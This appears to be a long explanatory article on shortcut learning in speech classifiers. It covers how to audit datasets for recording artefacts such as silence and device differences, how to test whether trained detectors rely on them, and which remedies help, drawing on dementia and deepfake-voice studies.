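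These results are evidence of a learned association, because the words were identical and the choices leaned consistently one way. The models may have learned it from recordings, or they may have recognised the voice or the noise and applied a stereotype learned from text. The language of the question can also affect the choice. With the same recordings of calm and emotional speakers, Gemini-3-Pro's judgements of competence leaned towards the stereotype by 35.8 points when the question was in English and against it by 41.4 points when it was in Chinese.

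## How can a dataset be checked for shortcuts before a model is trained?

Most of the shortcuts described so far were found only after researchers had published results on the data, though a few hours' work could have revealed several of them. An auditor looks for properties of the files, other than the speech itself, that predict the label. The easiest check is to tabulate the labels against the known facts about each file. The auditor can then compare simple measurements between the classes, and train one classifier on a single measurement and another on the pauses. These checks find correlations in the data, which a model trained later may or may not use.

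### Tabulating the labels

An auditor can look for possible shortcuts without analysing the audio by making a table of each speaker's label, device, site, recording date, file format and processing script, and counting how often each combination occurs. Counting speakers instead of clips stops a few people with many recordings from dominating the table.

*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* gives the original file formats of its Spanish dataset.

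| Original format | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 11,025 Hz, uncompressed | 16 | 2 |
| 44,100 Hz, AAC compression | 0 | 10 |
| 44,100 Hz, uncompressed | 0 | 1 |
| 48,000 Hz, uncompressed | 5 | 5 |

Without using any sound, a rule that picks the more common label in each row, and guesses in the last row, is right for about 32 of the 39 people (82%), compared with 21 (54%) for always answering "patient". The 82% is somewhat too high because the rule is tested on the same people it was derived from, but the labels are clearly imbalanced across the rows.

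The auditor has to look at the original files. The researchers converted these recordings to a common sample rate, and a table of formats made after the conversion would have shown no difference. Sometimes the information about the original format no longer exists. *XPPG-PCA* (Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues, 2025) uses a Dutch corpus of speech disorders recorded with two different microphones. All its files have a sample rate of 16,000 Hz, and the documentation omits the original rate.

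Occasionally the table shows that no later check can help. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) analyses the walking patterns of 133 people from three sites. Of these people, 98 came from two sites, one with only Parkinson's patients and the other with only healthy people, so within this group the effects of site and diagnosis cannot be separated.

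### Comparing one measurement at a time

Useful measurements include duration, length of silence, loudness, the highest frequency with appreciable energy, and the noise level in the pauses. *Check Your Audio Data* (Burkhardt et al., 2024) describes free software that correlates labels with such measurements and with the speakers' age and gender. The software can estimate age and gender from the voice if the dataset doesn't list them, but an illness or a poor microphone might distort those estimates.

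Splitting a class by source helps locate the cause of a difference. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) measured the silence at the start of clips in FakeAVCeleb, a collection of real and manipulated videos. The silence occurred in every type of manipulation that involved fake audio, while earlier work had found none in real clips. The 2019 fake-voice benchmark showed the reverse pattern. A single program generated all the fake voices in FakeAVCeleb, so the silence may be an artefact of that program.

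The Mann-Whitney test is a common way to compare a measurement between two classes, such as patients and controls. It takes every pair of one patient and one control and counts how often the patient has the higher value. The share of pairs in which this happens is also the AUC of a classifier that ranks people by that measurement alone.

Kopar and colleagues applied the test to the ADReSSo recordings. In the training set, a score for reverberation averaged 8.10 for patients and 5.90 for controls, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If the values are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.68. In the official test set, patients scored lower than controls, averaging 5.77 against 6.88, though that difference could be due to chance. A rule learned from the training set would have an AUC of about 0.42 on the test set, so it is worth auditing each part of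 a dataset separately. The score also depends on how the loudness of the speech fluctuates, so it may reflect how patients talk as well as the room.

Training a small classifier on a measurement such as duration can reveal patterns that a comparison of averages misses. Suppose every control's recording lasts four seconds, while half the patients' recordings last two seconds and the other half six. The averages are equal and the AUC of the raw duration is 0.5, but a decision tree would separate the groups perfectly by labelling only the four-second recordings as healthy.

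Müller and colleagues built a baseline of this kind, a classifier for fake voices that used only the length of the leading silence. The measured length depends on how quiet a sound must be to count as silence, so an auditor should try more than one threshold.

A measurement that predicts the label may reflect what is being labelled rather than an artefact. Halpern and colleagues check noise level, duration and speech rate one at a time as possible shortcuts for rating how severely a disorder affects speech. Someone who struggles to speak may take longer to read the same text, in which case duration is partly evidence of the disorder. Developers still need to compare a complex model with a baseline that uses duration alone, because a complex model that does no better has added nothing.

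### Training on the pauses

The most demanding check is to train a classifier to predict the label from the non-speech segments alone. Gauder and colleagues built a toolkit that does this for labelled speech datasets, and they treat better-than-chance performance as a sign of a spurious correlation between the recording conditions and the label.

The same research group had described a version of the test in detail in 2024, in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*. It works as follows:

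1. The Silero voice activity detector (VAD) gives each tenth of a second a probability of containing speech. Anything below 0.5 counts as non-speech.
2. Each non-speech segment goes into wav2vec 2.0 separately, so that the embeddings of the pauses contain no traces of the surrounding speech.
3. A small neural network scores the resulting embeddings in five-second pieces. The average is the score for the recording.
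4. The researchers divide the recordings into eight groups, train on seven and test on the eighth, and rotate until they have tested every group. They repeat the procedure 50 times with different random seeds.

Each person in these datasets made only one recording, so nobody was in both the training and the test data. With several recordings per person, all of a person's recordings would have to go in the same group.

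The mean AUCs in the 2024 test, up to 0.66 on ADReSSo and 0.75 on the Spanish dataset, were compared with the chance level of 0.5. The 50 repetitions show how much the AUC depends on the grouping, but not how much it would vary with other people. A standard formula gives a rough estimate of that variation. If the scores were unrelated to the diagnosis, 95% of AUCs would lie between 0.41 and 0.59 for the 158 people in ADReSSo, and between 0.32 and 0.68 for the 39 in the Spanish dataset. Both results are above these ranges, but each is the highest of several set-ups, which makes a high value by chance more likely than the formula assumes.

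### Setting the chance level by shuffling

A permutation test can take such details into account. The auditor shuffles the labels at random, repeats the whole analysis, and records the score. Doing this many times shows what scores the analysis produces when the labels are unrelated to the data.

The auditor has to shuffle the labels between speakers, not between clips. Suppose four patients and four controls each recorded 50 clips, and the noise level in each speaker's pauses is the same across all 50.

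| Group | Noise level of each speaker, in dB |
|---|---|
| Patients | −52, −54, −55, −60 |
| Controls | −57, −61, −63, −64 |

The patient has the noisier recording in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.94. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight people to call patients. Two of them give an AUC of at least 0.94, and another two give 0.06 or less, an equally strong difference in the other direction. A result this extreme therefore occurs by chance in 4 of 70 cases, which gives a p-value of 0.057. The difference is suspicious but just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

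The 400 clips contain only eight different noise levels. If the auditor instead shuffled the labels clip by clip, the test would treat the clips as 400 independent measurements. In that case, 95% of the shuffles would give an AUC between 0.44 and 0.56, and 0.94 would look impossible by chance.

With more speakers there are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the auditor draws some at random. If k of M shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

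p = (k + 1) / (M + 1)

*Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026), a study of brain scans, uses this formula with 200 shuffles, so the lowest p-value it can produce is 1/201, or about 0.005.

Each shuffle has to repeat every step that uses the labels. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) points out that these steps include choosing the best model and dividing people into groups, if the groups are meant to have equal proportions of each label. On a depression dataset, only 5% of shuffles scored above 0.676 when the choice of model was not repeated. Repeating it in every shuffle raised that threshold to 0.715, so a real score of 0.70 would no longer pass. The same problem arises when an auditor tries 20 measurements and reports the most suspicious one. If the measurements are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05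 is 64% even in a flawless dataset. The auditor can correct for this by recording the highest of the 20 scores in each shuffle and comparing the highest real score with those.

The average score over the label shuffles should be close to chance. If it is much higher, the same speakers are probably in both the training and the test data. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffled diagnoses between people but let each person's recordings appear in both the training and the test data. With voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled labels gave AUCs centred on 0.95, because the classifier could recognise each person. The true diagnoses gave about the same AUC, so there was little sign that the classifier had learned anything about Parkinson's disease.

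Shuffling labels only within each site tests whether the data predict the label beyond what the site reveals. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, unrestricted shuffles gave an average AUC of 0.498, while shuffles within sites gave 0.867, with 95% of them between 0.805 and 0.926. The real labels gave 0.908, inside that range. The data cannot show whether the classifier used the site or recognised the disease. The 98 people at the two single-label sites kept their correct diagnoses in every shuffle, so a classifier that recognised the disease would also have scored well on the shuffled labels.

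### When the alarm is false

A classifier can beat chance on "silence" that still contains some speech, and how much speech remains depends partly on the VAD threshold. In the 2024 test, the researchers checked some recordings and found that Silero rarely marked speech as non-speech at a threshold of 0.5. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma started at 0.8, so weak or slurred speech was more likely to be labelled as a pause.

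An auditor can check for leaked speech, breaths and the echo of the last word by lowering the threshold, discarding the quarter of a second on either side of each stretch of speech, and listening to the segments that the classifier scores most confidently. If the classifier's performance then falls to chance, leakage is a likely explanation, although having less audio could also contribute to the drop.

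The pauses themselves may be a symptom of dementia. *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) lists more frequent pauses among its candidate markers. Taking the same number of equally long non-speech clips from each speaker removes most of the information about how much that person pauses, but keeps the sound of the pauses. In fake-voice detection, even that sound can be legitimate evidence, as Liu and colleagues point out, so an auditor who gets a positive silence test on such data needs to identify the cue before calling it a shortcut.

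### When a clean result is wrong

A microphone changes the recorded speech, but the change may be almost undetectable in a quiet pause. Suppose that in some high band the speech has a level of 40 dB, the room tone 5 dB, and the recorder's own electrical noise 10 dB. A microphone that weakens the band by 12 dB lowers the speech to 28 dB. In the pauses, the total level falls only from 11.2 to 10.1 dB because the recorder's noise dominates. A classifier trained on the pauses could therefore miss a difference that one trained on the speech could easily use.

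If the recordings include an interviewer, the auditor can also try to predict the participant's label from the interviewer's speech, which was recorded through the same microphone. Interviewers may also talk differently to patients, so a successful prediction may not be due to the recording conditions alone. Liu, Feng and colleagues did something similar with the Pitt corpus.

The 2024 paper notes that pitch and speech rhythm can be measured only where someone is speaking, but that recording conditions still affect the measurements. For example, background noise can make software report half or double the true pitch. If one class has noisier recordings, these errors can become a shortcut that the silence test can't detect.

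Cleaning the audio before the check makes a near-chance score weaker evidence that the dataset has no shortcuts. On the Spanish dataset, evening out the volume and then reducing the noise brought the silence score close to chance, but Ferrer and colleagues point out that a correlation may still remain in the speech. Amiri and colleagues also found that classifiers could exploit what denoising left behind or added.

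A dataset can contain a shortcut even if one measurement shows no difference between the groups. Kopar and colleagues found no significant difference in noise level between patients and controls in ADReSSo, but a classifier using only the non-speech segments predicted the diagnosis better than chance.

Finally, the silence test can miss a real problem when the dataset is small. With 20 patients and 20 controls, an AUC between 0.32 and 0.68 is consistent with guessing, so the test would usually miss a difference in recording conditions that produces an AUC of 0.65. An auditor can check for this by planting a shortcut, much as Amiri and colleagues did with emotions. For example, the auditor can add a faint hum to the recordings of 20 of the 40 speakers, chosen at random, label those speakers "positive", and run the silence test on the new labels. If the test misses the hum, it would probably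 also miss a real difference of that size.

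## How can one tell that a trained model relies on a shortcut?

The most direct way is to change only the suspected cue in a recording and see whether the model's output changes. Finding an artefact in the training data does not prove that the model relies on it, since a model may not use it, just as the dog classifier of Bolaños and colleagues did not use the clocks in its training clips. Poor results on new recordings are not proof either, because domain shift can also cause them.

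### Where the traces in a fake recording come from

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues use a graph of how each file is produced to distinguish shortcuts from domain shift. An arrow from one quantity to another means the first influences the second.

The graph starts with what produced the speech, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis program, which determines whether the file is real or fake. Synthesis leaves intrinsic traces, such as errors in the phase of the sound waves. Developers' choices leave pipeline artefacts, such as differences in loudness or in the amount of silence around the speech. Channel effects, such as phone compression, also alter the waveform, but they don't depend on whether the speech is real. The detector turns the waveform into an embedding and uses the embedding to make a decision.

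A detector has a shortcut, by this definition, if two conditions hold:

1. In the training data, a pipeline artefact is statistically associated with the label.
2. The detector's embedding depends on that artefact even when the intrinsic traces stay the same.

Suppose a program produces two fake speech files with identical synthesis errors, but one starts with 0.05 seconds of silence and the other with 0.8 seconds. An ideal detector would give both files the same embedding. If the embeddings differ, and the length of the silence predicted the label in training, both conditions for a shortcut hold. Domain shift can occur without either condition, as when a new phone codec hides the synthesis errors from a detector that had learned to use only those errors.

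The second condition is weaker than reliance, because a network can encode a property that does not affect its decision. The definition also requires someone to decide which traces are intrinsic. Rubio and colleagues assume that pauses contain hardly any intrinsic traces, but Zhang and colleagues had found that detectors could recognise some converted speech from its pauses alone.

### Silence in the data and in the decision

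To check the first condition, Rubio and colleagues measured eleven properties of each file and compared their distributions in real and fake speech. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. Properties of the non-speech segments differed strongly between real and fake speech in the 2019 benchmark, less in the 2021 evaluation set, and hardly at all in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, from which the organisers had trimmed the silence. The difference remained in the ASVspoof 5 training files, so adding them to the 2019 training data increased the imbalance.

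For the second condition, they trained five versions of a detector built on XLS-R, a self-supervised speech model, and altered the test files in 13 ways. They added four seconds of zeros or white noise at the start or end, removed frequency bands, added noise throughout, or changed the peak level. They altered either only the fake files or all files, and measured the detection cost, which weights accepted fakes and rejected real files by the harm they do. The decision threshold stayed where it had worked best on unaltered files. They report the relative rise:

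δ = (cost after − cost before) / cost before

When Rubio and colleagues put zeros before the fake files, δ was 63.73 for a version trained on the 2019 data without silence trimming and 0.49 for a version whose training included randomly trimmed files. They conclude that the models trained with trimming are "fully decoupled" from the artefact.

### What the ratio hides

The first of these detectors had a cost of only 0.004 on unaltered files, so even a modest increase gives a huge ratio. The other had a cost of 0.203 on the same files. Multiplying each starting cost by 1 + δ gives the cost after the change, as in the table for the 2019 evaluation set.

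| Training of the detector | Unaltered files | δ, zeros before fakes | Cost, zeros before fakes | Cost, zeros before all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data, XLS-R kept fixed | 0.109 | +1.43 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 2019 data | 0.004 | +63.73 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2019 data, with trimming | 0.203 | +0.49 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.006 | +15.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, with trimming | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

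After the change, one detector's cost rose about sixtyfold to 0.26. The added errors were fakes that it now accepted, so it did rely on silence. But its cost was still similar to that of the detector trained with trimming (0.30), so the change mostly removed its advantage and did not make it worse than the other detector.

Rubio and colleagues also conclude that more training data does not solve the problem, because δ was still 15.60 for the version trained on both collections. In absolute terms, however, that version's rise was about 0.09, compared with about 0.26 without the extra data and 0.10 for the version trained on trimmed 2019 data. Its cost after the change was also the lowest of the five.

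The last row contradicts the claim that trimming made the detector's decisions fully independent of non-speech. Adding zeros before every file doubled this detector's cost, and adding white noise before every file raised it to 0.91. Neither change raised the cost when applied only to the fakes, so the new errors must be rejected real files. The detector therefore treated added non-speech as a sign that a file was fake, perhaps only because four seconds of it was unfamiliar. The training that used trimming also added echoes, noise and phone compression, so its effects are not due to trimming alone.

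The ratio also distorts the comparison between datasets. With white noise before the fakes, δ for the detector trained on untrimmed 2019 data was 65.95 on the 2019 evaluation set but only 0.67 on the 2021 set. Rubio and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker link between silence and label in the 2021 files. But the cost on unaltered 2021 files was already 0.302, so a δ of 0.67 is an absolute rise of 0.20, not much less than the 0.26 on the 2019 set.

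### Does the change affect only the cue?

A large effect from altering the audio is evidence of a shortcut only if the alteration leaves the legitimate cues in place. Removing all frequencies below 2,000 Hz from every file produced the largest relative rise in the experiment, increasing one detector's cost metric by a factor of more than 70. Rubio and colleagues do not call this a shortcut, because that band contains much of the speech and probably many traces of synthesis.

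Adding silence comes closer to this, but it can affect the speech too. The detector's training clips were about 4.04 seconds long. If the researchers kept only the first 4.04 seconds of each lengthened test file, four seconds of leading zeros would have left less than 0.04 seconds of the original audio. Zeros at the end would have left the speech in place, yet they raised the most affected detector's detection cost from 0.004 to about 0.18, so cropping cannot explain the whole effect.

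Padding can also change how a network represents the adjacent speech, as Elabid and Arar found with WavLM. An attention mask, which makes later layers ignore the padding, only partly undid the change. XLS-R may react differently, but a padding test still needs a control, such as a detector trained on data in which silence does not predict the label.

For contrast, Rubio and colleagues tested phone compression, which raised the detection cost of the 2019 detectors by similar proportions, 68% with trimming and 81% without. They expect this pattern from domain shift, which affects models whether or not they learned the shortcut.

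### Detectors that are worse than guessing

Researchers can also plant an artefact in the training data and see whether a model learns it. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) altered every file of one class in the 2019 benchmark, for example by adding white noise to all the fakes. They then tested each detector twice, first with the noise on the fakes and then with it on the real files. A detector that has learned that noise means "fake" will score misleadingly well on the first test, and on the second it will label real files fake and fakes real.

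Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, repeated this with a version of AASIST trained on randomly distorted audio. The table gives equal error rates (EERs) for AASIST and for a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a simpler statistical classifier. The artefact was always on the fake files in training.

| Planted artefact | GMM, fakes altered in test | GMM, real files altered in test | AASIST, fakes altered in test | AASIST, real files altered in test |
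|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.95% |
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 97.85% | 0.52% | 36.03% |
| Zeros in the pauses | 0.57% | 90.53% | 0.56% | 27.06% |
| µ-law, a telephone encoding | 0.38% | 82.02% | 1.62% | 1.64% |
| Random loudness | 7.83% | 9.00% | 1.32% | 9.88% |

Without any planted artefact, the GMM had an EER of 7.92%. An EER of 99.99% means it gave almost every fake a higher score than the real files. It had therefore learned to use the noise to separate the classes almost perfectly.

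Both detectors learned to use white noise, but only the GMM used the telephone encoding, although the encoding marked the fake class just as reliably for AASIST. The class that carries the artefact can also matter. AASIST's EER was only 1.90% when the zeros were in the real files during training and in the fake files during testing.

These experiments measure what a type of detector would learn from flawed data, not what an existing detector has learned. They also use an extreme flaw, with the artefact in every training file of one class and none of the other. To save computation, Sahidullah and colleagues varied the share of altered files only in the test data, so the results do not show how weak a correlation can be before a detector stops learning it.

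### Regression on the detector's scores

An EER cannot show whether an artefact raised the scores of fakes or lowered those of real files. Shim and colleagues therefore model each file's score s as

s = μ + d·y + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + ε

Here y is 1 for a real file and 0 for a fake, μ is a baseline, d is the normal gap between the classes, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Δ₁ is 0 if the test file had the same treatment as the real training files and 1 otherwise. Δ₂ is defined the same way for the fake training files.

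For the GMM and MP3 compression, the estimates were d = 0.287, β₁ = −0.513 and β₂ = 0.513. When the artefact is on the same class in training and test, a real file matches the real training files (Δ₁ = 0, Δ₂ = 1) and its score rises by 0.513. A fake's score falls by 0.513, so the gap between the classes grows to 0.287 + 1.026 = 1.313. When the artefact is on one class in training and the other in test, the gap becomes 0.287 − 1.026 = −0.739, and the average fake scores higher than the average real file. For loudness, β₂ was only 0.002, so the gap hardly changed.

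Sahidullah and colleagues extended the regression to data without planted shortcuts. They took one measurement of each file, such as its share of non-speech, and compared how common that value was in real and fake training files. The nuisance score is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so a value three times as common in real files scores ln 3, or about 1.1. They then estimated how much the detector's score changed with the nuisance score, using a mixed-effects model to allow for differences between speakers and between spoofing programs.

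In real files, AASIST's score rose by 3.89 for each unit of the nuisance score for non-speech, compared with a gap of 7.63 between the classes. For an estimate of the noise level, the slope was only −0.18, so AASIST's scores were much more closely linked to silence than to noise. In fake files, however, the slope for non-speech was −1.49, whereas fakes with realistic silences would be expected to score higher if the detector simply treated long silences as a sign of real speech. The regression found an association, but files with different amounts of silence may also differ in other ways.

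They used the same approach for speaker verification, which checks whether two clips come from the same person. In a public dataset of celebrity interviews, the equal error rate was 0.39% when the matching clips came from the same recording and 2.63% when they came from different ones. In both tests, the non-matching clips came from people of the same gender and country. In the regression, having the same speaker added 0.534 points of similarity, and having the same recording added another 0.171. Some of the 0.171 may come from the voice itself, since a person's voice varies less within one interview than between days.

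### Masking parts of a recording

Explanation methods can be used without first suspecting a particular cue. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, estimate which parts of a clip influenced a classifier's decision. They divide the clip into segments of a tenth of a second and make about 3,000 copies, each with a random 20% to 40% of the segments replaced by zeros or noise. They run the classifier on every copy and train a second, simpler model to predict the classifier's score from which segments were masked. The segments that help most with this prediction are the important ones.

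They tested the method on an emotion dataset by adding a cough at a random point in every clip labelled "happy". The classifier's AUC for happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which suggests that it had learned to detect coughs. The explanations ranked the 0.1-second segments containing the cough above the others with an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.5 for random ranking.

In one example, a classifier trained on the original data mainly used the word "great", but the explanation also gave some importance to an added cough. The classifier could not have learned to associate coughs with happiness, because nobody had added coughs to its training data. A highlighted sound may therefore be unfamiliar to the model rather than a learned shortcut. Comparing explanations across many clips, or with those of a model trained on other data, would help to distinguish the two.

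In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) combined explanations with an intervention to study three fake-voice detectors, AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS. All three were built on WavLM and had equal error rates of about 4% to 5% on ASVspoof 5. Three researchers spent about 40 hours examining the moments in 100 recordings that most influenced the detectors' decisions. AASIST's decisions often depended on pauses and background sound, while CA-MHFA used short speech sounds and SLS used word endings and gaps in the spectrum.

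To check whether fake-speech detectors rely on pauses, Staněk and colleagues replaced most of the embedding of each pause with the average for pauses in real speech. AASIST's equal error rate rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%. But at its original threshold, AASIST accepted 99.99% of the fakes as real, compared with 47.01% for SLS and 5.50% for CA-MHFA.

These results are compatible because the EER uses a new threshold for each test. Suppose two fakes score −3 and −2, two real files score 2 and 3, and the threshold is 0. If the new pauses raise every score by 4, all four files pass. The real files still score higher than the fakes, so a threshold of 4 would separate them and the EER remains 0%. The pauses thus shifted AASIST's scores a lot but changed their order little. A developer who looked only at the EER would have missed a change that made the detector useless at its usual threshold.

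This does not prove that AASIST's use of pauses is a shortcut, because synthesis can leave real evidence in the pauses. Blurring the loudest speech sounds also raised AASIST's EER much more, to 17.81%. Staněk and colleagues suggest that the detector reacted to the unnatural edit itself, which is a risk with any masking test.

### From highlighted moments to named sounds

Listening to highlighted moments in hundreds of clips takes a long time. In September 2026, Bolaños and colleagues automated this step for their classifiers of everyday sounds. They keep the most important 10% of each clip, and six audio-language models describe that audio. A text model then looks for up to five descriptions that recur across 30 clips of a class but not in other classes. The method keeps a description if at least three audio models support it.

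Four of the five classifiers trained on misleading data had learned a shortcut, judging by their loss of accuracy without the accompanying sound. The method identified three of the shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speech for liquids. For the bird classifier, whose shortcut was wind, its output was only "continuous sound". For the dog classifier, its output did not include clocks, which the classifier had not learned to use.

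Some descriptions were wrong or misleading. The list for a classifier trained on applause without laughter included "explosion" and "beep". The beeps were probably music that the masking had cut into short pieces. Someone who did not know which sounds the researchers had chosen would have to investigate these descriptions too. The results also cover only five pairs of easily recognisable sounds.

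### Does a transcribed word depend on its own sound?

A speech recogniser can write the right word without using much of its sound. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replace the audio of one word with silence and measure how much less probable the model then considers that word. They give the model the correct preceding words both times, so that an earlier mistake cannot affect the result. For a word of one token, the measure is

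ln(probability with the original audio / probability with the word silenced)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the ratio is 1.5, and the model's prediction of the word depends little on the word's own sound. If it falls to 0.009 instead, the ratio is 100. Sailor and colleagues treat a ratio of 2 or less as low.

The test covered six models, including Whisper, on audiobooks, meetings and talks. Depending on the model, 33% to 49% of the correctly transcribed single words had a low ratio. When the models transcribed the edited audio freely, they still wrote 76% to 83% of the words in the fifth with the lowest ratios, but only about 1% of those in the fifth with the highest. The word error rate did not reflect this. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average error rate, 5.2%, but 43.7% of its correct words had a low ratio.

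A low ratio is not necessarily a fault, because transcription involves using context and the neighbouring sounds can contain traces of a missing word. The measure shows where a model could write a likely word that the speaker never said. However, it needs a correct transcript with the timing of each word, so it cannot assess text that a recogniser produces during silence, where there is no correct word to test.

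### When nobody suspects the artefact

Most of these methods can only confirm or rule out a cue that someone already suspects. The table compares what each method could find if no one suspected a particular cue.

| Method | What the researcher has to choose | What it could find unsuspected |
|---|---|---|
| Altering test files | The property to alter | Nothing outside the chosen properties |
| Planting an artefact | The artefact and the class | Nothing about existing data |
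| Regression on scores | The measurements | Nothing that nobody measured |
| Masking short segments | The segment length | Brief sounds, such as coughs or clicks |
| Naming recurring sounds | The models that describe them | Recurring sounds that those models recognise |
| Silencing words | The words to test | Words that depend little on their sound, but not the reason |

Building a detector from separate models can make a shortcut easy to see, but only if researchers have built a model for that cue. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined five small models, each trained to recognise one kind of synthesis error. When they added a sixth that used only the lengths of silences, the equal error rate (EER) on the 2019 benchmark fell from 19.76% to about 12%. For one synthesis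 program, the sixth model gave odds of almost 10 to 1 for "fake", while the other five gave little or no evidence.

Explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut, but people may not recognise it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use. When participants had no warning about possible shortcuts, none of the three kinds of explanation tested helped them notice the problem. Some methods also highlighted the planted signal in models that did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring explanations and reaches a more favourable conclusion about some of them.

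The blurred background, which was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes, resembles many recording artefacts. A cough occupies a few segments of a clip, but a microphone's frequency response affects all of them, so masking a few at a time leaves the cue in the rest. An audio-language model is also unlikely to describe a missing frequency band as a sound. To look for such artefacts without knowing which property matters, researchers can record the same speakers at the same time on several devices and compare the model's outputs. If the outputs differ, the model is sensitive to the device, and researchers can then check whether the device predicted the label in the training data.

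## Which remedies remove a shortcut, and what do they cost?

The most reliable remedy is to record every class under the same conditions, so that those conditions don't predict the label. Developers working with an existing dataset can't do this, but they can process the files, vary them at random during training, or change the training objective. These methods often weaken a shortcut without removing it, and some also destroy real evidence for the label.

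### Recording every class on every device

A team that studies an illness can record patients and healthy volunteers in the same rooms, with the same microphones and over the same weeks. If it needs two sites, each site has to record both groups in about the same proportions. If one clinic records 90 patients and 10 volunteers, and another records 10 patients and 90 volunteers, a model can predict 90% of the labels from the site alone. The team also needs to note the device, room, date and processing of each file. This takes little effort at the time, and several of the later remedies depend on it.

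One task in DCASE, a yearly series of sound-recognition competitions, uses such a design. Programs have to identify which of ten surroundings, such as a park or a tram, a one-second recording comes from. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, which four devices recorded side by side in European cities. Because the devices recorded the same places, recognising the device does little to help a model identify the scene.

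The device still affects accuracy, a problem called domain shift that balanced recording does not prevent. The organisers' baseline system was right on 62.8% of clips from a high-quality recorder but on only 52.9% and 54.2% of clips from two consumer devices.

The main drawback of balanced recording is the work of collecting the data, especially from people who are ill. Kovalev and Manocha reduced this work for SEAM, their detector of scripted speech, by choosing existing collections with overlapping sound quality. Some podcasts are nearly as clean as studio readings, and recordings of Wikipedia articles vary in microphone and room. The overlap was only partial, and without other defences their model still learned to treat clean audio as scripted.

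### One script for all files

Using the same preprocessing script for every class prevents differences between scripts from becoming a shortcut. SEAM converts all files to one channel at 16,000 Hz, filters out frequencies below 70 Hz, sets the same average loudness and limits the peaks. But the files already differ before preprocessing, so a shared script can turn one difference between them into another.

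Suppose a script trims the start of each file until the sound level comes within 40 dB of the file's loudest point. The background noise is 35 dB below that point in the patients' files and 55 dB below it in the volunteers' files. The script therefore removes the volunteers' opening pauses but keeps the patients', because the noise in them is above the threshold. If the developers then remove the noise, the patients' pauses remain, and the length of the opening pause still predicts the label.

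Denoising recordings before trimming them avoids this problem but can cause another, because denoisers distort noisier recordings more. On the Pitt corpus, classifiers trained on denoised speech did worse on new recordings than one trained on the original audio.

Trimming silence is common in research on fake voices. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) cuts silence from two ASVspoof datasets because some speech generators produce exact zeros in pauses. *Explainability by Design* (2026) trims silence only from the start and end of each file. It measures loudness and how often the waveform crosses zero; the second measure helps to distinguish a soft "s" from silence.

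Trimming does not always lower a detector's benchmark score. King mentions a detector from 2024 that achieved a leading result on the 2019 benchmark after training on trimmed speech. But trimming may make particular kinds of fakes harder to detect. Elabid and Arar cite earlier evidence that this happens with speech from end-to-end synthesis programs, which use a single network for the whole process, even when the detector is retrained. Trimming can also make a detector sensitive to silence in a new way. One of the detectors that Rubio and colleagues trained on trimmed speech rejected real files with added silence.

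### Random starts and added noise

Developers can leave a cue in the data but make it unreliable by varying it at random in every class. *DeepFake Doctor* tested this on a detector of manipulated videos. The fake voices in its dataset start with a short silence, and the detector's training clips had always begun at the start of the video. The researchers instead started each clip at a random point, so that most clips would miss the opening silence.

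The table gives the AUC for one version of the detector, tested on kinds of manipulation that were not in its training data.

| Training clips | All fakes, silence kept | All fakes, silence trimmed | Fake voice with real picture, silence kept | Fake voice with real picture, silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of the video | 95.2% | 79.5% | 100.0% | 53.7% |
| From a random point | 93.9% | 93.7% | 93.9% | 92.6% |

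On videos with fake voices over real pictures, the original detector was almost perfect with the silence left in and close to guessing with it trimmed off. Random starts lowered its score by about 6 points on the untrimmed videos and raised it by 39 on the trimmed ones. A second version improved less on the trimmed videos, from 38.7% to 63.0%, so it had evidently learned little about these fakes beyond the silence.

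SEAM uses noise in a similar way. Kovalev and Manocha collected about 14 hours of room tone, breathing and microphone noise, and mixed a random piece into 40% to 70% of each training clip. On job interviews, this gave an AUC of 0.899, compared with 0.820 for SpecAugment, a general method that blanks out random parts of a spectrogram.

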